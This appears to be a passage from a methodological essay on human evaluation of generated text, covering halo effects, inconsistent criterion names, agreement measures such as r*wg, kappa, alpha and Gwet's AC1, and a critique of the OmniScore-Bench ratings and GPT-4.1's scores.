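### Separating the halo effect from real correlation

Collecting the scores separately can reduce the halo effect. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) describes a competition between systems that turned structured facts into sentences. Crowd workers saw the facts when they judged overall quality. They judged naturalness in a separate task without seeing the facts, so they couldn't lower a sentence's naturalness score for a factual error.

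In OmniScore-Bench, clarity would be the easiest criterion to rate separately, because a reader can judge it without the source. If separate clarity ratings correlated less strongly with faithfulness, the shared sheet probably contributed to the original correlation.

Another check compares scores between the two annotators who rate each item. Suppose annotator A's clarity scores correlate at 0.7 with A's faithfulness scores, but at only 0.3 with annotator B's faithfulness scores. Much of the 0.7 then comes from how A scores rather than from the texts. B's faithfulness scores should also correlate more strongly with A's faithfulness scores than with A's clarity scores. If they don't, the two criteria aren't working as separate measures. This check can't detect a halo effect that both annotators share, for example when the same elegant sentence impresses them both.

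Editing the texts gives more direct evidence. A researcher could change one number in a faithful summary and nothing else. Under the OmniScore-Bench guidelines, the ratings for informativeness, plausibility and faithfulness could all legitimately fall, but the clarity rating should not, so a drop in clarity would indicate a halo effect. The researcher could also do the reverse, adding grammatical mistakes that leave the meaning intact and checking whether the faithfulness rating falls.

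Mondshine and colleagues damaged summaries with edits that each targeted one criterion, which comes close to this design. However, they used the edits to spread out the scores and don't report how each edit affected the other criterion. Some edits would also have been hard to interpret. One inserted an unrelated sentence to reduce completeness, but a sentence about free cake samples in a summary about a new species of fish also makes the summary less coherent. Removing random words to reduce coherence can also remove content.

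Researchers can also use factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying dimensions that would explain the correlations among many scores. If one dimension explained nearly all of them, the four criteria would in effect measure the same thing. But four scores per item are too few to show that there are four dimensions, because the method needs several questions about each one. For faithfulness, for example, annotators might answer separate questions about added, altered and missing claims. Factor analysis also can't show why scores are correlated, so researchers would still need edited texts or separate ratings to identify a halo.

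Alam and colleagues don't report correlations between their four criteria. Such correlations would be harder to interpret because the scores are concentrated at 4 and 5 and so vary little.

### Names without fixed meanings

The same criterion name often refers to different qualities, so researchers may not avoid these problems by choosing criteria that others have already tested. In *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020) examined 165 papers from two conference series on text generation, published between 2000 and 2019. The papers contained 478 evaluations of single criteria, under 204 names. Howcroft and colleagues grouped the criteria by what the researchers had actually measured, which left 71 distinct criteria.

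Fluency had 15 different meanings, some of which combined several qualities. Informativeness and clarity had four each, and at least one meaning of each was that the content was correct relative to the input, which is close to what Alam and colleagues call faithfulness. Comparing clarity scores from two papers may therefore mean comparing readability with accuracy.

Howcroft and colleagues found that papers gave no definition for 279 of the 478 evaluations and left out the question put to annotators for 311. They also found 50 questions that combined two or more criteria, such as asking how grammatical and readable a text was. There is evidence that such questions make scores vary more, because people weight the parts differently. The OmniScore-Bench definition of informativeness has the same problem because it combines relevance, completeness, correctness and usefulness. A complete summary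 that contains an error may get a 4 from one annotator and a 2 from another.

The exact counts depend on judgement. When Howcroft and colleagues tested their own agreement on which quality a paper had measured, Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.25 among the five annotators who agreed best. They revised their instructions again before the final round. Specialists who spent 25 to 30 minutes on each paper often couldn't tell what it had evaluated, which also supports the study's main point.

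*Standard Quality Criteria Derived from Current NLP Evaluations for Guiding Evaluation Design* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025) proposes a shared set of 114 criteria, based on surveys covering 933 evaluations. It defines each criterion by what would make one system better than another; for grammaticality, the better system produces fewer grammatical errors. It sorts the criteria partly by what the evaluator needs to look at, such as the output alone, the output with its input, or something outside both. Each of the four OmniScore-Bench criteria covers several of the 114.

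| OmniScore-Bench criterion | Closest standard criteria in Belz and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Informativeness | Informativeness, which concerns the amount of information in the output; coverage of topics given in the input |
| Clarity | Clarity; fluency; grammaticality; nonredundancy |
| Plausibility | Semantic correctness, meaning that the output is logical and fits common sense; coherence; consistency with input |
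| Faithfulness | Absence of additions; absence of omissions; consistency with input |

Belz and colleagues reserve one faithfulness criterion, absence of omissions, for outputs that should contain everything in the input and nothing else. This suits a translation or a paraphrase, but a summary has to omit things, so coverage of the main topics is a better criterion for it.

Belz and colleagues intend researchers to select from the 114 criteria only the few that matter for their system, and they describe an evaluation of hotel descriptions that used five. Standard names would make it easier to compare studies, but annotators would still have to understand the distinctions and apply them. When a paper's criterion name, definition and instructions to annotators conflict, Belz and colleagues go by the instructions, because those determine what annotators scored.

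### Why keep separate scores

Merging criteria is reasonable when they nearly always give the same result, but even in translation, where the correlation is 0.69, fluency accounts for only about half of the variation in adequacy (0.69² ≈ 0.48). The other half includes both annotators' random errors and translations that read well but change the meaning.

The invented scores below show what a single average would hide. They follow the narrower definitions that GPT-4.1 received for summaries.

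| Summary | Informativeness | Clarity | Plausibility | Faithfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent, but invents an important fact | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Accurate, but badly written | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

An editor could repair the badly written summary without opening the article. Readers of the fluent one would have no reason to suspect an error, and an editor would have to check it against the article to find the invented fact. The systems that produced the two summaries would also need different fixes.

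Separate scores are useful here because plausibility stays high when faithfulness falls. Under the human guidelines, the invented fact could lower both scores, which would then no longer show that the summary was believable but wrong. Alam and colleagues could give human annotators the same boundaries they gave GPT-4.1 by adding a few sentences to the guidelines. This would remove much of the overlap in the definitions, but probably not the halo effect, because the annotators were already told to judge each criterion independently.

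## How agreement between annotators is calculated

When two annotators have scored every summary, a researcher can start by calculating the percentage of summaries to which both gave the same score. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures for language research, James (2026) considers this percentage a useful baseline but warns that it can overstate reliability. Two annotators who both give mostly 5s will often match by chance. The percentage also ignores the size of a disagreement, so a 5 and a 4 count the same as a 5 and a 1.

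Other measures count close scores as partial agreement, compare the disagreement with some standard, or do both. The choice of standard matters most, because it can change the result from nearly 1 to nearly 0 for the same scores.

### The index behind the OmniScore-Bench figures

Alam and colleagues report an index called r\*wg, which starts from the variance of the scores that one item received. If n annotators gave the scores x, with mean x̄, the variance is

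s² = Σ(x − x̄)² / (n − 1)

With two annotators, the variance is half the squared difference between their scores. Scores of 5 and 4 have a variance of 0.5, and scores of 5 and 3 have a variance of 2.

To turn the variance into an index, a researcher divides it by a reference variance and subtracts the result from 1. O'Neill lists two reference variances. One is the variance of scores spread evenly over the scale, as if annotators picked each point equally often. For a scale with A points it is (A² − 1)/12, which is 2 for five points. The other is the greatest possible variance, which occurs when half the annotators give a 1 and half give a 5. The mean is then 3, every score is two points away from it, and the variance is 4. On a five-point scale the two versions are

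rwg = 1 − s²/2

r\*wg = 1 − s²/4

O'Neill allows the name r\*wg for both versions, but Alam and colleagues describe the one that compares the observed variance with the greatest possible variance, so r\*wg refers to that version from here on. Therefore, rwg = 2 × r\*wg − 1. Annotators who pick points evenly at random have an average variance of 2, which corresponds to an rwg of 0 and an r\*wg of 0.5.

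| Two scores | s² | rwg | r\*wg | r\*wg if the variance is divided by n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 and 4 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.94 |
| 5 and 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 5 and 2 | 4.5 | −1.25 | −0.125 | 0.44 |
| 5 and 1 | 8 | −3 | −1 | 0 |

The last column is included because some researchers calculate the observed variance by dividing by n instead of n − 1, and Alam and colleagues don't say which they used. With two annotators, dividing by n halves the observed variance, so even random scoring across the whole scale would get 0.75. Their overall r\*wg of 0.84 corresponds to a typical gap (root mean square) of about 1.1 points if they divided by n − 1 and 1.6 if they divided by n. The negative values occur because the observed variance uses n − 1 while the reference variance uses n, a mismatch that O'Neill criticises in this family of indices.

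The choice of reference also affects how a result is described. O'Neill reproduces one set of verbal labels in which values from 0.51 to 0.70 are moderate and values from 0.71 to 0.90 are strong, whichever version a researcher uses. The same scores can therefore show strong agreement by r\*wg (0.84) but moderate agreement by rwg (0.68). The better-known cut-off of 0.70 has little justification, and O'Neill traces it to what amounted to a phone call.

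The full name in the paper is r\*wg(j), where the j means that the researcher averages the variances of several ratings before dividing. An older index, rwg(j), rises with the number of ratings even when annotators agree no more closely. With an average variance of 1.5, it is 0.40 for two ratings and 0.77 for ten. The newer index doesn't have this problem. Alam and colleagues cite the 1984 article that introduced the older index, but their description and the asterisk both indicate that they used the newer one.

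### What other measures subtract as chance

In the invented scores below, annotators A and B rate two batches of ten summaries. The mixed batch ranges from terrible to excellent, while every summary in the good batch gets a 4 or a 5.

| Summary | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed batch, A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Mixed batch, B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
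| Good batch, A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Good batch, B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The annotators are equally close in both batches. They match on six summaries and differ by one point on the other four.

**Cohen's kappa** compares the observed share of exact matches, pₒ, with the share expected by chance, pₑ:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

To get pₑ, the researcher multiplies the share of items to which A gave a particular score by the share to which B gave it, then adds up the products for all the scores. This is how often the two would match if each gave scores in the same proportions as before but ignored the items. In the mixed batch, each annotator uses every score for a fifth of the items, so pₑ is 5 × 0.2² = 0.20. In the good batch, each gives a 5 to 70% of the items and a 4 to the other 30%, so pₑ is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and the observed agreement of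 60% is barely higher. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same formula and treats kappa values above 0.6 as acceptable. For more than two annotators, Fleiss' kappa counts matching pairs of scores and uses one set of score proportions, pooled across all annotators.

**Weighted kappa** gives partial credit when two ratings are close but not identical. With quadratic weights, a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. Chance agreement is still estimated from how often each annotator gives each rating.

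**Krippendorff's alpha** compares disagreements instead of matches:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

The expected disagreement comes from pairing scores at random from the whole pool, regardless of item or annotator. If disagreement is the squared gap and every item has two scores, the formula simplifies to

α = 1 − average s² / variance of all the scores together

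Alpha has the same form as rwg and r\*wg, but those divide the average s² by 2 and 4 respectively, while alpha divides it by the observed variance of all the scores. In both batches the average s² is 0.2, but the variance of all 20 scores is 2.11 in the mixed batch and only 0.22 in the good one. James also points out that alpha works with missing scores and any number of annotators.

**The intraclass correlation** (ICC) has no explicit chance term. It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between items:

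ICC = item variance / (item variance + error variance)

Wong and Paritosh (2022) work through the simplest version in *k-Rater Reliability*, where the error variance is the average s². The item variance is the variance of the items' average scores minus the part due to error, which is half the error variance when there are two annotators. In the mixed batch, the error variance is 0.20 and the item variance is 2.11 − 0.10 = 2.01.

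Other versions of the ICC ignore a constant difference between annotators. For the earlier pair whose scores were always one point apart (5, 4, 3 and 2 against 4, 3, 2 and 1), the consistency version is a perfect 1, while alpha is 0.71 and r\*wg is 0.875. If a paper reports "the ICC" without naming the version, readers can't tell whether one annotator's consistently harsher scoring counted as disagreement.

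**Gwet's AC1** uses the same formula as kappa but a different chance term:

pₑ = Σπ(1 − π) / (K − 1)

Here π is the average share of ratings that fall in a category, and K is the number of categories. This is equivalent to multiplying 1/K, the probability that two random guesses match, by an estimate of how often annotators guess. The estimate is highest when the scores are spread evenly and falls as they concentrate in fewer categories. In the mixed batch, pₑ is 0.20 for both AC1 and kappa. In the good batch, it drops to 0.105 for AC1 but rises to 0.58 for kappa. AC2 is the weighted version for ordered scales. *PrivDev* (2026) describes it as AC1 with quadratic weights in both the observed and the chance terms.

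| Measure | Mixed batch | Good batch |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matches | 60% | 60% |
| r\*wg | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| rwg | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Weighted kappa (quadratic) | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (squared gaps) | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| ICC for one annotator's scores | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Gwet's AC2 (quadratic) | 0.90 | 0.96 |

Weighted kappa, alpha and the ICC have nearly the same values in the mixed batch and similar values in the good one. Wong and Paritosh cite a 1973 proof that the ICC and quadratically weighted kappa are equivalent. Alpha with squared differences departs from them mainly in small samples. The main difference among the measures is that these three fall sharply when the scores bunch together, while r\*wg and Gwet's coefficients don't.

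AC1 also depends on how many categories are counted. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of how doctors read scans, defines K as the number of categories in the rating scale, which is five here. Counting only the two scores that appear in the good batch lowers AC1 from 0.55 to 0.31.

### Two annotators who ignore the texts

Imagine that two annotators never read the texts. Each picks a score at random for every item, giving a 5 with probability 0.50, a 4 with probability 0.35 and a 3 with probability 0.15. Their average score is

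0.50 × 5 + 0.35 × 4 + 0.15 × 3 = 4.35

and the variance is about 0.53. Since each score is independent of the item and of the other annotator's score, the average variance within an item is also 0.53. This gives

r\*wg = 1 − 0.53/4 ≈ 0.87

The annotators give the same rating on 39.5% of the items, differ by one point on 45.5% and differ by two points on 15%. Because they never use the lower half of the scale, their ratings can't be far apart. The index compares them with annotators whose ratings are split between 1s and 5s, so a shared habit of giving high marks counts as agreement. The stricter rwg is still 0.74, which is also strong according to the verbal labels.

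Alpha is about 0 because the variance within items is as large as the variance of all the scores. Kappa, weighted kappa and the ICC are also about 0. AC1 is 0.29. AC2, the version for ordered scales, is about 0.85, so replacing r\*wg with AC2 would hardly protect against this problem.

The example shows that a high r\*wg doesn't rule out random scoring. Annotators who read every text carefully could produce the same figure if the texts were mostly good, and r\*wg and an average score can't distinguish the two cases. The example isn't evidence that the annotators of OmniScore-Bench, or of any other collection, scored at random.

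To check from the individual scores whether the annotators responded to the summaries, a researcher can pair each of A's scores with B's score for a randomly chosen item and recalculate the index. In the mixed batch, r\*wg would fall from 0.95 to about 0.50, so the annotators must have responded to the summaries. In the good batch, it would stay at about 0.95. Alpha includes this comparison in its denominator.

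### When nearly every text is good

A low alpha can also mislead. Suppose 500 translations all deserve a 5 for clarity. Two careful annotators both give a 5 to 475 of them, and on each of the other 25, one annotator or the other gives a 4. They agree on 95% of the translations, but alpha is slightly below 0. This happens because the translations don't really differ in clarity, so all the variation in the scores comes from the 25 disagreements. If every score were a 5, alpha would be undefined, because observed and expected disagreement would both be zero.

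Researchers call the combination of high raw agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox, and it occurs regularly in practice. *Exposía* (2026), a study of how people assess academic writing, found that when graders rarely applied a penalty, alpha was 0 or below despite high raw agreement. The grammar ratings in SEAHORSE, a multilingual collection of rated summaries, show a similar gap. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators answered yes to a question about completeness 11.8% of the time. On that question, kappa was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846.

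In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) asked three evaluators to classify 57 medical trials. For whether a trial had randomised individuals or whole communities, observed agreement was 84.2%, but kappa was 0.042 and AC1 was 0.881. They conclude from such cases that AC1 may always be the better choice. According to *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, Gwet objects that kappa's chance term can approach 1, although chance agreement should never exceed 0.5.

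However, kappa did reflect a real problem in these data. One evaluator never chose "community", another chose it four times and the third six times. If the 84.2% is the share of trials on which all three agreed, the two who used the label both chose it on only one trial. That reading would also explain how AC1 can be higher than 84.2%. The evaluators agreed on the ordinary trials but rarely on which ones were unusual. Zec and colleagues also attribute the bunching of answers in another question, about trial design, to evaluators who lacked the expertise to recognise less common designs. AC1 was still 0.781 for that question. Its formula treats bunching as a sign that annotators know the answer, even when, as here, it comes partly from their not knowing.

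The same problem can arise with faithfulness. If 95% of summaries are faithful, two annotators can agree on nearly all of them without reliably noticing invented facts. That may be acceptable to a researcher who wants a general estimate of quality, but agreement on the faithful summaries is almost irrelevant to one who is testing whether an automatic evaluator can find the unfaithful 5%.

A low alpha from a batch of uniformly good texts therefore doesn't show whether the annotators were careless or could tell good texts from bad but had no bad ones to rate. Adding poor texts, as Mondshine and colleagues did with their damaged summaries, can settle this, but the new alpha describes the new mixture rather than the original batch.

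### Choosing a measure

| Measure | What it compares disagreement with | What a researcher can learn |
|---|---|---|
| r\*wg, rwg | A fixed variance, 4 or 2 on a five-point scale | How close the scores are on the scale |
| Kappa | Matches expected from each annotator's habits | Whether annotators choose the same category for the same items more often than their habits predict |
| Weighted kappa | The same, with credit for near misses | The same for ordered scores |
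| Alpha | The spread of all the scores | Whether scores for the same item are closer than scores picked at random, even if some are missing |
| ICC | The differences between items | How well the scores separate better items from worse ones |
| AC1, AC2 | A chance level that falls as scores bunch | How often annotators agree, if the bunching reflects the items rather than habit |

For a scheme such as OmniScore-Bench, r\*wg and alpha complement each other well. A high r\*wg with a low alpha means annotators rarely differ by much, but their scores barely distinguish the items. If both are high, annotators give similar scores that also distinguish the items. The distribution of scores should be reported too, since it shows whether bunched scores could explain a low alpha.

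Some researchers choose one measure to avoid the effects of bunching. *Exposía* relies mainly on quadratic-weighted raw agreement, which is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared gap between ratings to the largest possible squared gap. On a five-point scale with two annotators, that equals 1 − s²/8. It rises and falls with r\*wg and has the same weakness. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four people check 60 items from a test of AI judges. They reported AC1 for two yes-or-no questions because nearly all the answers were yes, which is a fair reason. They also used AC2 for coherence on a 1–5 scale, where it was 0.50. The coherence scores varied enough for alpha to be informative, since genuine explanations averaged about 4.5 and deliberately empty or mismatched ones about 1.9.

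Values from different measures aren't on the same scale. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying the usual verbal labels for kappa to AC1. The earlier comparison of the two coefficients used those labels for both, so the same ratings from one pair of raters showed "moderate" agreement by kappa (0.565) and "substantial" agreement by AC1 (0.757).

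Each of these figures is also an estimate from a limited number of items, so James recommends publishing a confidence interval with it. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) calculated its interval by drawing 2,000 random samples of its items, keeping each item's three scores together, and recalculating alpha for each sample. An interval can show that a figure means very little, as with the kappa of 0.042 in the medical trials, whose interval ran from −1 to 1.

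Another index, awg, tries to correct for bunching directly. Its reference is the greatest variance possible for the item's own average score, so an average near the top of the scale doesn't automatically count as agreement. On a five-point scale with k annotators and an average of M,

awg = 1 − 2s² / [(6M − M² − 5) × k/(k − 1)]

According to O'Neill, awg needs at least four annotators on a five-point scale, one fewer than the number of points. Its reference variance assumes that at least one person gave a 1 and at least one gave a 5. With two annotators, this is possible only if the average is exactly 3. An average of 4.5, for example, can only come from a 5 and a 4, so the two annotators disagree as much as that average allows, yet awg is 0.71. With four annotators, awg works for averages from 2 to 4, but many OmniScore-Bench items would still average above 4.

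### What averaging two scores does to error

All the agreement figures so far are for individual scores, but researchers who use OmniScore-Bench compare their evaluators with the average of two scores, which is more reliable than either score alone. If the annotators' errors are independent, averaging halves the error variance and reduces the typical error by about 29%.

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k scores. For two scores it is

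ICC of the average = 2 × ICC / (1 + ICC)

Averaging raises an ICC of 0.50 to 0.67 and an ICC of 0.80 to 0.89. The gain is largest in the middle of the range. In the good batch, the ICC rises only from 0.10 to 0.18. For the annotators who ignore the texts, it stays at 0. Their averages cluster more tightly around 4.35 than their individual scores do, so they look more stable, but they contain no information about the texts.

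Wong and Paritosh tested how averaging affects agreement on WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs that people had rated for similarity of meaning. They collected two new sets of ratings, each with 13 scores per pair. Alpha was 0.574 between single scores from the two sets and 0.940 between averages of 13 scores. They recommend reporting both kinds of figure, because the reliability of single scores describes the annotation process and the reliability of the averages describes the data that other researchers will use.

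A study can look contradictory if readers confuse the reliability of single ratings with the reliability of a panel's average. In *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026), the same expert ratings had an alpha of 0.443, which describes single ratings, and an ICC of 0.888, which describes the average of the whole panel. With ten reviewers, averaging alone would raise a reliability of 0.443 to 0.888. The paper instead attributes the difference to reviewers who were consistently harsh or lenient, because its version of the ICC also ignores such differences.

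The average of two annotators' scores still contains a good deal of error. If the variance within items is 0.5, this average has an error variance of 0.25, so it typically lies half a point from the average that a very large panel would give. An automatic evaluator that predicted the large panel's average perfectly would still seem to make mistakes on data like OmniScore-Bench's, and some of them would be the annotators' errors.

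Averaging doesn't remove errors that annotators share, such as a halo effect that raises both faithfulness scores. Adding more annotators with the same weakness would only make the wrong score look more certain.

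## One scheme applied to five tasks

OmniScore-Bench uses the same four criteria and five-point scale for all 8,617 items, so readers can compare agreement across tasks within a single study. Alam and colleagues took the items from the test sets of six existing datasets.

| Dataset | Rated text | Languages | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vārta | News headline | Assamese, Bengali, English, Hindi | 2,000 |
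| FLORES | Translation of an English sentence | Bengali, Hindi | 1,000 |
| MultiNativQA | Answer to a question about local or everyday matters | Arabic, Assamese, Bengali, Hindi, Nepali | 2,580 |
| Natural Questions | Answer to a Google search query | English | 500 |
| XL-Sum | Summary of a BBC article | Arabic, Bengali, English, Hindi | 2,037 |
| ParaSCI | Paraphrase of a sentence from a scientific paper | English | 500 |

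People probably wrote the summaries and headlines as well as the FLORES translations. According to *XL-Sum* (Hasan, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2021), its summaries are the bold paragraphs, one or two sentences long, that BBC journalists put at the top of their articles. Vārta's headlines come from news outlets. The Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI), where most of the team works, has released the data. QCRI's Hugging Face page for the release, *OmniScore*, gives the number of rows (about 581,000) but not the origin of the texts.

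If the texts came from the datasets themselves, the headline scores rate headlines written by newspaper editors. The paper calls the averages "generation quality" and says that some tasks are harder for models, but ratings of human writing can't show that.

### Scores and agreement by task

Each cell below gives the mean score followed by r\*wg, and the last column converts the overall r\*wg to the stricter rwg.

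| Task (dataset) | Informativeness | Clarity | Plausibility | Faithfulness | Overall | Overall rwg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines (Vārta) | 4.23 / 0.88 | 4.47 / 0.88 | 4.53 / 0.88 | 4.43 / 0.89 | 4.41 / 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Translation (FLORES) | 4.36 / 0.88 | 4.32 / 0.82 | 4.46 / 0.89 | 4.41 / 0.88 | 4.39 / 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Answers (MultiNativQA) | 4.47 / 0.85 | 4.41 / 0.86 | 4.49 / 0.89 | 4.42 / 0.86 | 4.45 / 0.86 | 0.72 |
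| Answers (Natural Questions) | 4.39 / 0.88 | 4.04 / 0.76 | 4.07 / 0.86 | 4.07 / 0.85 | 4.14 / 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Summaries (XL-Sum) | 4.24 / 0.81 | 4.15 / 0.68 | 4.41 / 0.82 | 4.21 / 0.82 | 4.25 / 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Paraphrases (ParaSCI) | 3.95 / 0.71 | 3.91 / 0.70 | 3.89 / 0.76 | 3.60 / 0.77 | 3.84 / 0.73 | 0.46 |
| All items | 4.31 / 0.84 | 4.30 / 0.80 | 4.42 / 0.86 | 4.30 / 0.85 | 4.33 / 0.84 | 0.68 |

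These figures come from the paper's table. The means in the paper's text differ from the table's for every dataset, such as 3.55 for paraphrases. The text also puts translation at around 0.88 or higher on all four criteria, although the table has 0.82 for clarity. The table is the safer source because its overall means match the averages of the four criteria.

Converting r\*wg to rwg doubles the differences between tasks. By the verbal labels that O'Neill reproduces, all six datasets show strong agreement on r\*wg, but only headlines, translation and MultiNativQA do on rwg. Agreement on rwg is moderate for Natural Questions and the summaries, and below moderate for the paraphrases.

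An r\*wg of 0.89 corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.9 points on the scale between the two annotators, and 0.73 to a gap of about 1.5 points. The gap is widest for the clarity of summaries, at 1.6 points. If the team divided by n instead of n − 1 when calculating the variance, the gaps were about 40% wider.

Clarity has the lowest agreement of the four criteria overall, even though it is the only one that annotators can judge without looking at the source or knowing any facts. When annotators disagree about clarity, they can't settle it by checking anything, and the guidelines ask them to weigh fluency and conciseness together.

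### Whether some tasks are harder to judge

Alam and colleagues conclude that some tasks are harder for annotators to judge consistently. They suggest that paraphrasing is hard to judge because it is often unclear where preserving the meaning ends and acceptable rewording begins. If that were the main problem, annotators should disagree most about faithfulness. But faithfulness has the highest agreement of the four paraphrase criteria (0.77), even though its mean is the lowest in the whole table. Lower agreement on clarity (0.70) and informativeness (0.71) reduces the overall figure for paraphrasing.

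Agreement also rises with the mean score, with a correlation of 0.72 across the 24 combinations of dataset and criterion, and still 0.58 without the paraphrases. A ceiling effect would produce this pattern even if every task were equally hard to judge. Two scores that average 4.5 can only be a 5 and a 4, whereas two that average 3.5 can be as far apart as a 5 and a 2.

The ceiling doesn't explain all the differences in agreement, though. The faithfulness of answers in Natural Questions has a mean of 4.07 and an agreement of 0.85, while the clarity of summaries has a slightly higher mean, 4.15, but an agreement of only 0.68. That is lower than two annotators would get by picking 3s, 4s and 5s at random, in the same proportions. Their r\*wg would be at least 0.75, because scores confined to those three points can't have a variance above 1. Only the clarity of summaries and the clarity and informativeness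 of paraphrases fall below 0.75 in the table.

In those cells, either some annotators gave 1s and 2s to texts their partners liked, or one annotator was regularly harsher than the other. The paper's chart of the ratings shows hardly any 1s or 2s outside paraphrasing, but if it shows averages, a 2 paired with a 5 would appear as a 3.5. The individual scores would show which explanation is right.

Low agreement on a dataset may not be due to the task, because task, dataset, language and annotators change together in OmniScore-Bench. The paraphrasing data consists of 500 English sentences from scientific papers, and annotators without the relevant background may have struggled with the vocabulary rather than with judging paraphrases. English is a less likely cause, because Natural Questions is also entirely English and its agreement is 0.84.

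It is harder to rule out that the paraphrase figure partly reflects a mismatch between two annotators. Alam and colleagues recruited annotators separately for each language and don't say how many there were, so the same two people may have rated all 500 paraphrases. If one of them marked everything a point lower than the other, that alone would reduce r\*wg from 1 to 0.875.

The paper reports agreement only for whole datasets, but its design allows a fairer comparison. Hindi and Bengali each have about 500 headlines, 500 translations, 500 answers and 500 summaries, so agreement on each task could be calculated within a single language. This would prevent differences between languages from affecting the comparison. If the same people worked on all four tasks, it would also remove most of the effect of differences between annotators.

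Dealing with the ceiling would take some deliberately poor texts for every task, like the damaged summaries that Mondshine and colleagues used.

### Human scores and GPT-4.1's scores

GPT-4.1 scored the training data on the same four criteria. Each cell in the table below gives the human mean on the test set, followed by GPT-4.1's mean on the training set.

| Task | Informativeness | Clarity | Plausibility | Faithfulness |
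|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 4.23 / 3.76 | 4.47 / 4.84 | 4.53 / 4.90 | 4.43 / 4.45 |
| Translations | 4.36 / 4.56 | 4.32 / 4.63 | 4.46 / 4.68 | 4.41 / 4.11 |
| Answers | 4.46 / 3.29 | 4.35 / 3.64 | 4.42 / 4.03 | 4.36 / 3.56 |
| Summaries | 4.24 / 1.62 | 4.15 / 4.31 | 4.41 / 4.58 | 4.21 / 3.15 |
| Paraphrases | 3.95 / 3.30 | 3.91 / 4.51 | 3.89 / 4.72 | 3.60 / 2.70 |

The two sets of averages are close for translations and fairly close for headlines. For summaries, they differ by 2.62 points on informativeness, the difference between a summary that "covers most key points" and one that "misses almost all" of them.

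Differences in which summaries were scored can't explain much of that gap. GPT-4.1 scored summaries in 11 languages and people scored summaries in four of them, but all the summaries came from BBC sites with a similar editorial style. GPT-4.1 also gave almost the same average score, 1.64, to a separate development set of 10,581 summaries.

A more likely cause is that GPT-4.1 scored informativeness purely by coverage, which doesn't suit very short summaries. A summary that covers very few key points gets a 2, and most XL-Sum summaries are less than a tenth as long as their articles. In an example from Hasan and colleagues, the summary says that Yahoo is looking into e-book advertising to increase its earnings. The article also explains that Yahoo has applied for patents, that readers could accept more distracting adverts in return for bigger discounts, and that Amazon and Kobo devices already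 show adverts. A model that checks coverage point by point will find most of this missing, even though the summary will satisfy a person who asks whether it conveys the story.

Hasan and colleagues asked people roughly that question. Two annotators per language checked about 250 summaries each, and both agreed that the summary conveyed what the article was about in 91% of cases for Hindi and Bengali, 98% for Arabic and over 99% for English. The human mean of 4.24 in OmniScore-Bench fits these results well, but it fits the guidelines less well because they also ask for completeness. Perhaps the benchmark's annotators judged each text by what a one-sentence summary can reasonably hold.

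Faithfulness shows a smaller gap of 1.06 points, and the type of error probably matters here. Hasan and colleagues also asked whether the summary contained anything that a reader couldn't infer from the article. In the four languages, at least one annotator said yes for between 25% (Arabic) and 37% (English) of summaries. Across all the languages they checked, more than three quarters of these summaries had only added things like a first name, a job title or the full form of an acronym. One summary gave Joe Biden's first name, which wasn't in the article. GPT-4.1 had to penalise such additions, but a person might not notice or mind them.

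The mix of languages may also have contributed. In *Multilingual Summarization with Factual Consistency Evaluation*, Aharoni, Narayan and colleagues (2022) ran XL-Sum's training summaries through a model that tests whether one text follows from another. The model accepted an average of 49% of summaries in the four languages that people rated for OmniScore-Bench and 38% in the seven that only GPT-4.1 scored. Aharoni and colleagues call their figures strikingly low and warn that the model may have wrongly rejected some summaries.

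Two more runs would separate these causes. GPT-4.1 could score the 2,037 test summaries under its existing instructions, which would remove any difference in the items. It could then score them again under the human guidelines, which would isolate the effect of the instructions.

The gap between GPT-4.1's ratings and people's appears in answers as well as summaries. GPT-4.1 rated the development set's answers, which all come from MultiNativQA, 2.79 for informativeness and 3.01 for faithfulness. People rated the MultiNativQA answers in the test set 4.47 and 4.42. GPT-4.1's rule about uncertain facts applied only to faithfulness, so it can't explain the gap in informativeness.

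On the smaller set of items that both people and GPT-4.1 scored, r\*wg was 0.90, higher than the 0.84 between the human annotators. Alam and colleagues take this as evidence that the labels are a reliable substitute for human judgement, but a combined figure can hide a large disagreement on one part of the data. If the shared set had the same mix of tasks as the test set, the informativeness of summaries would account for about 6% of the ratings, and a gap of 2.6 points on every one of those would lower the combined figure by only about 0.05. The index is also higher when scores are bunched together, as the example of the annotators who never read the texts showed, so 0.90 is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears.

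### Testing automatic evaluators on the ratings

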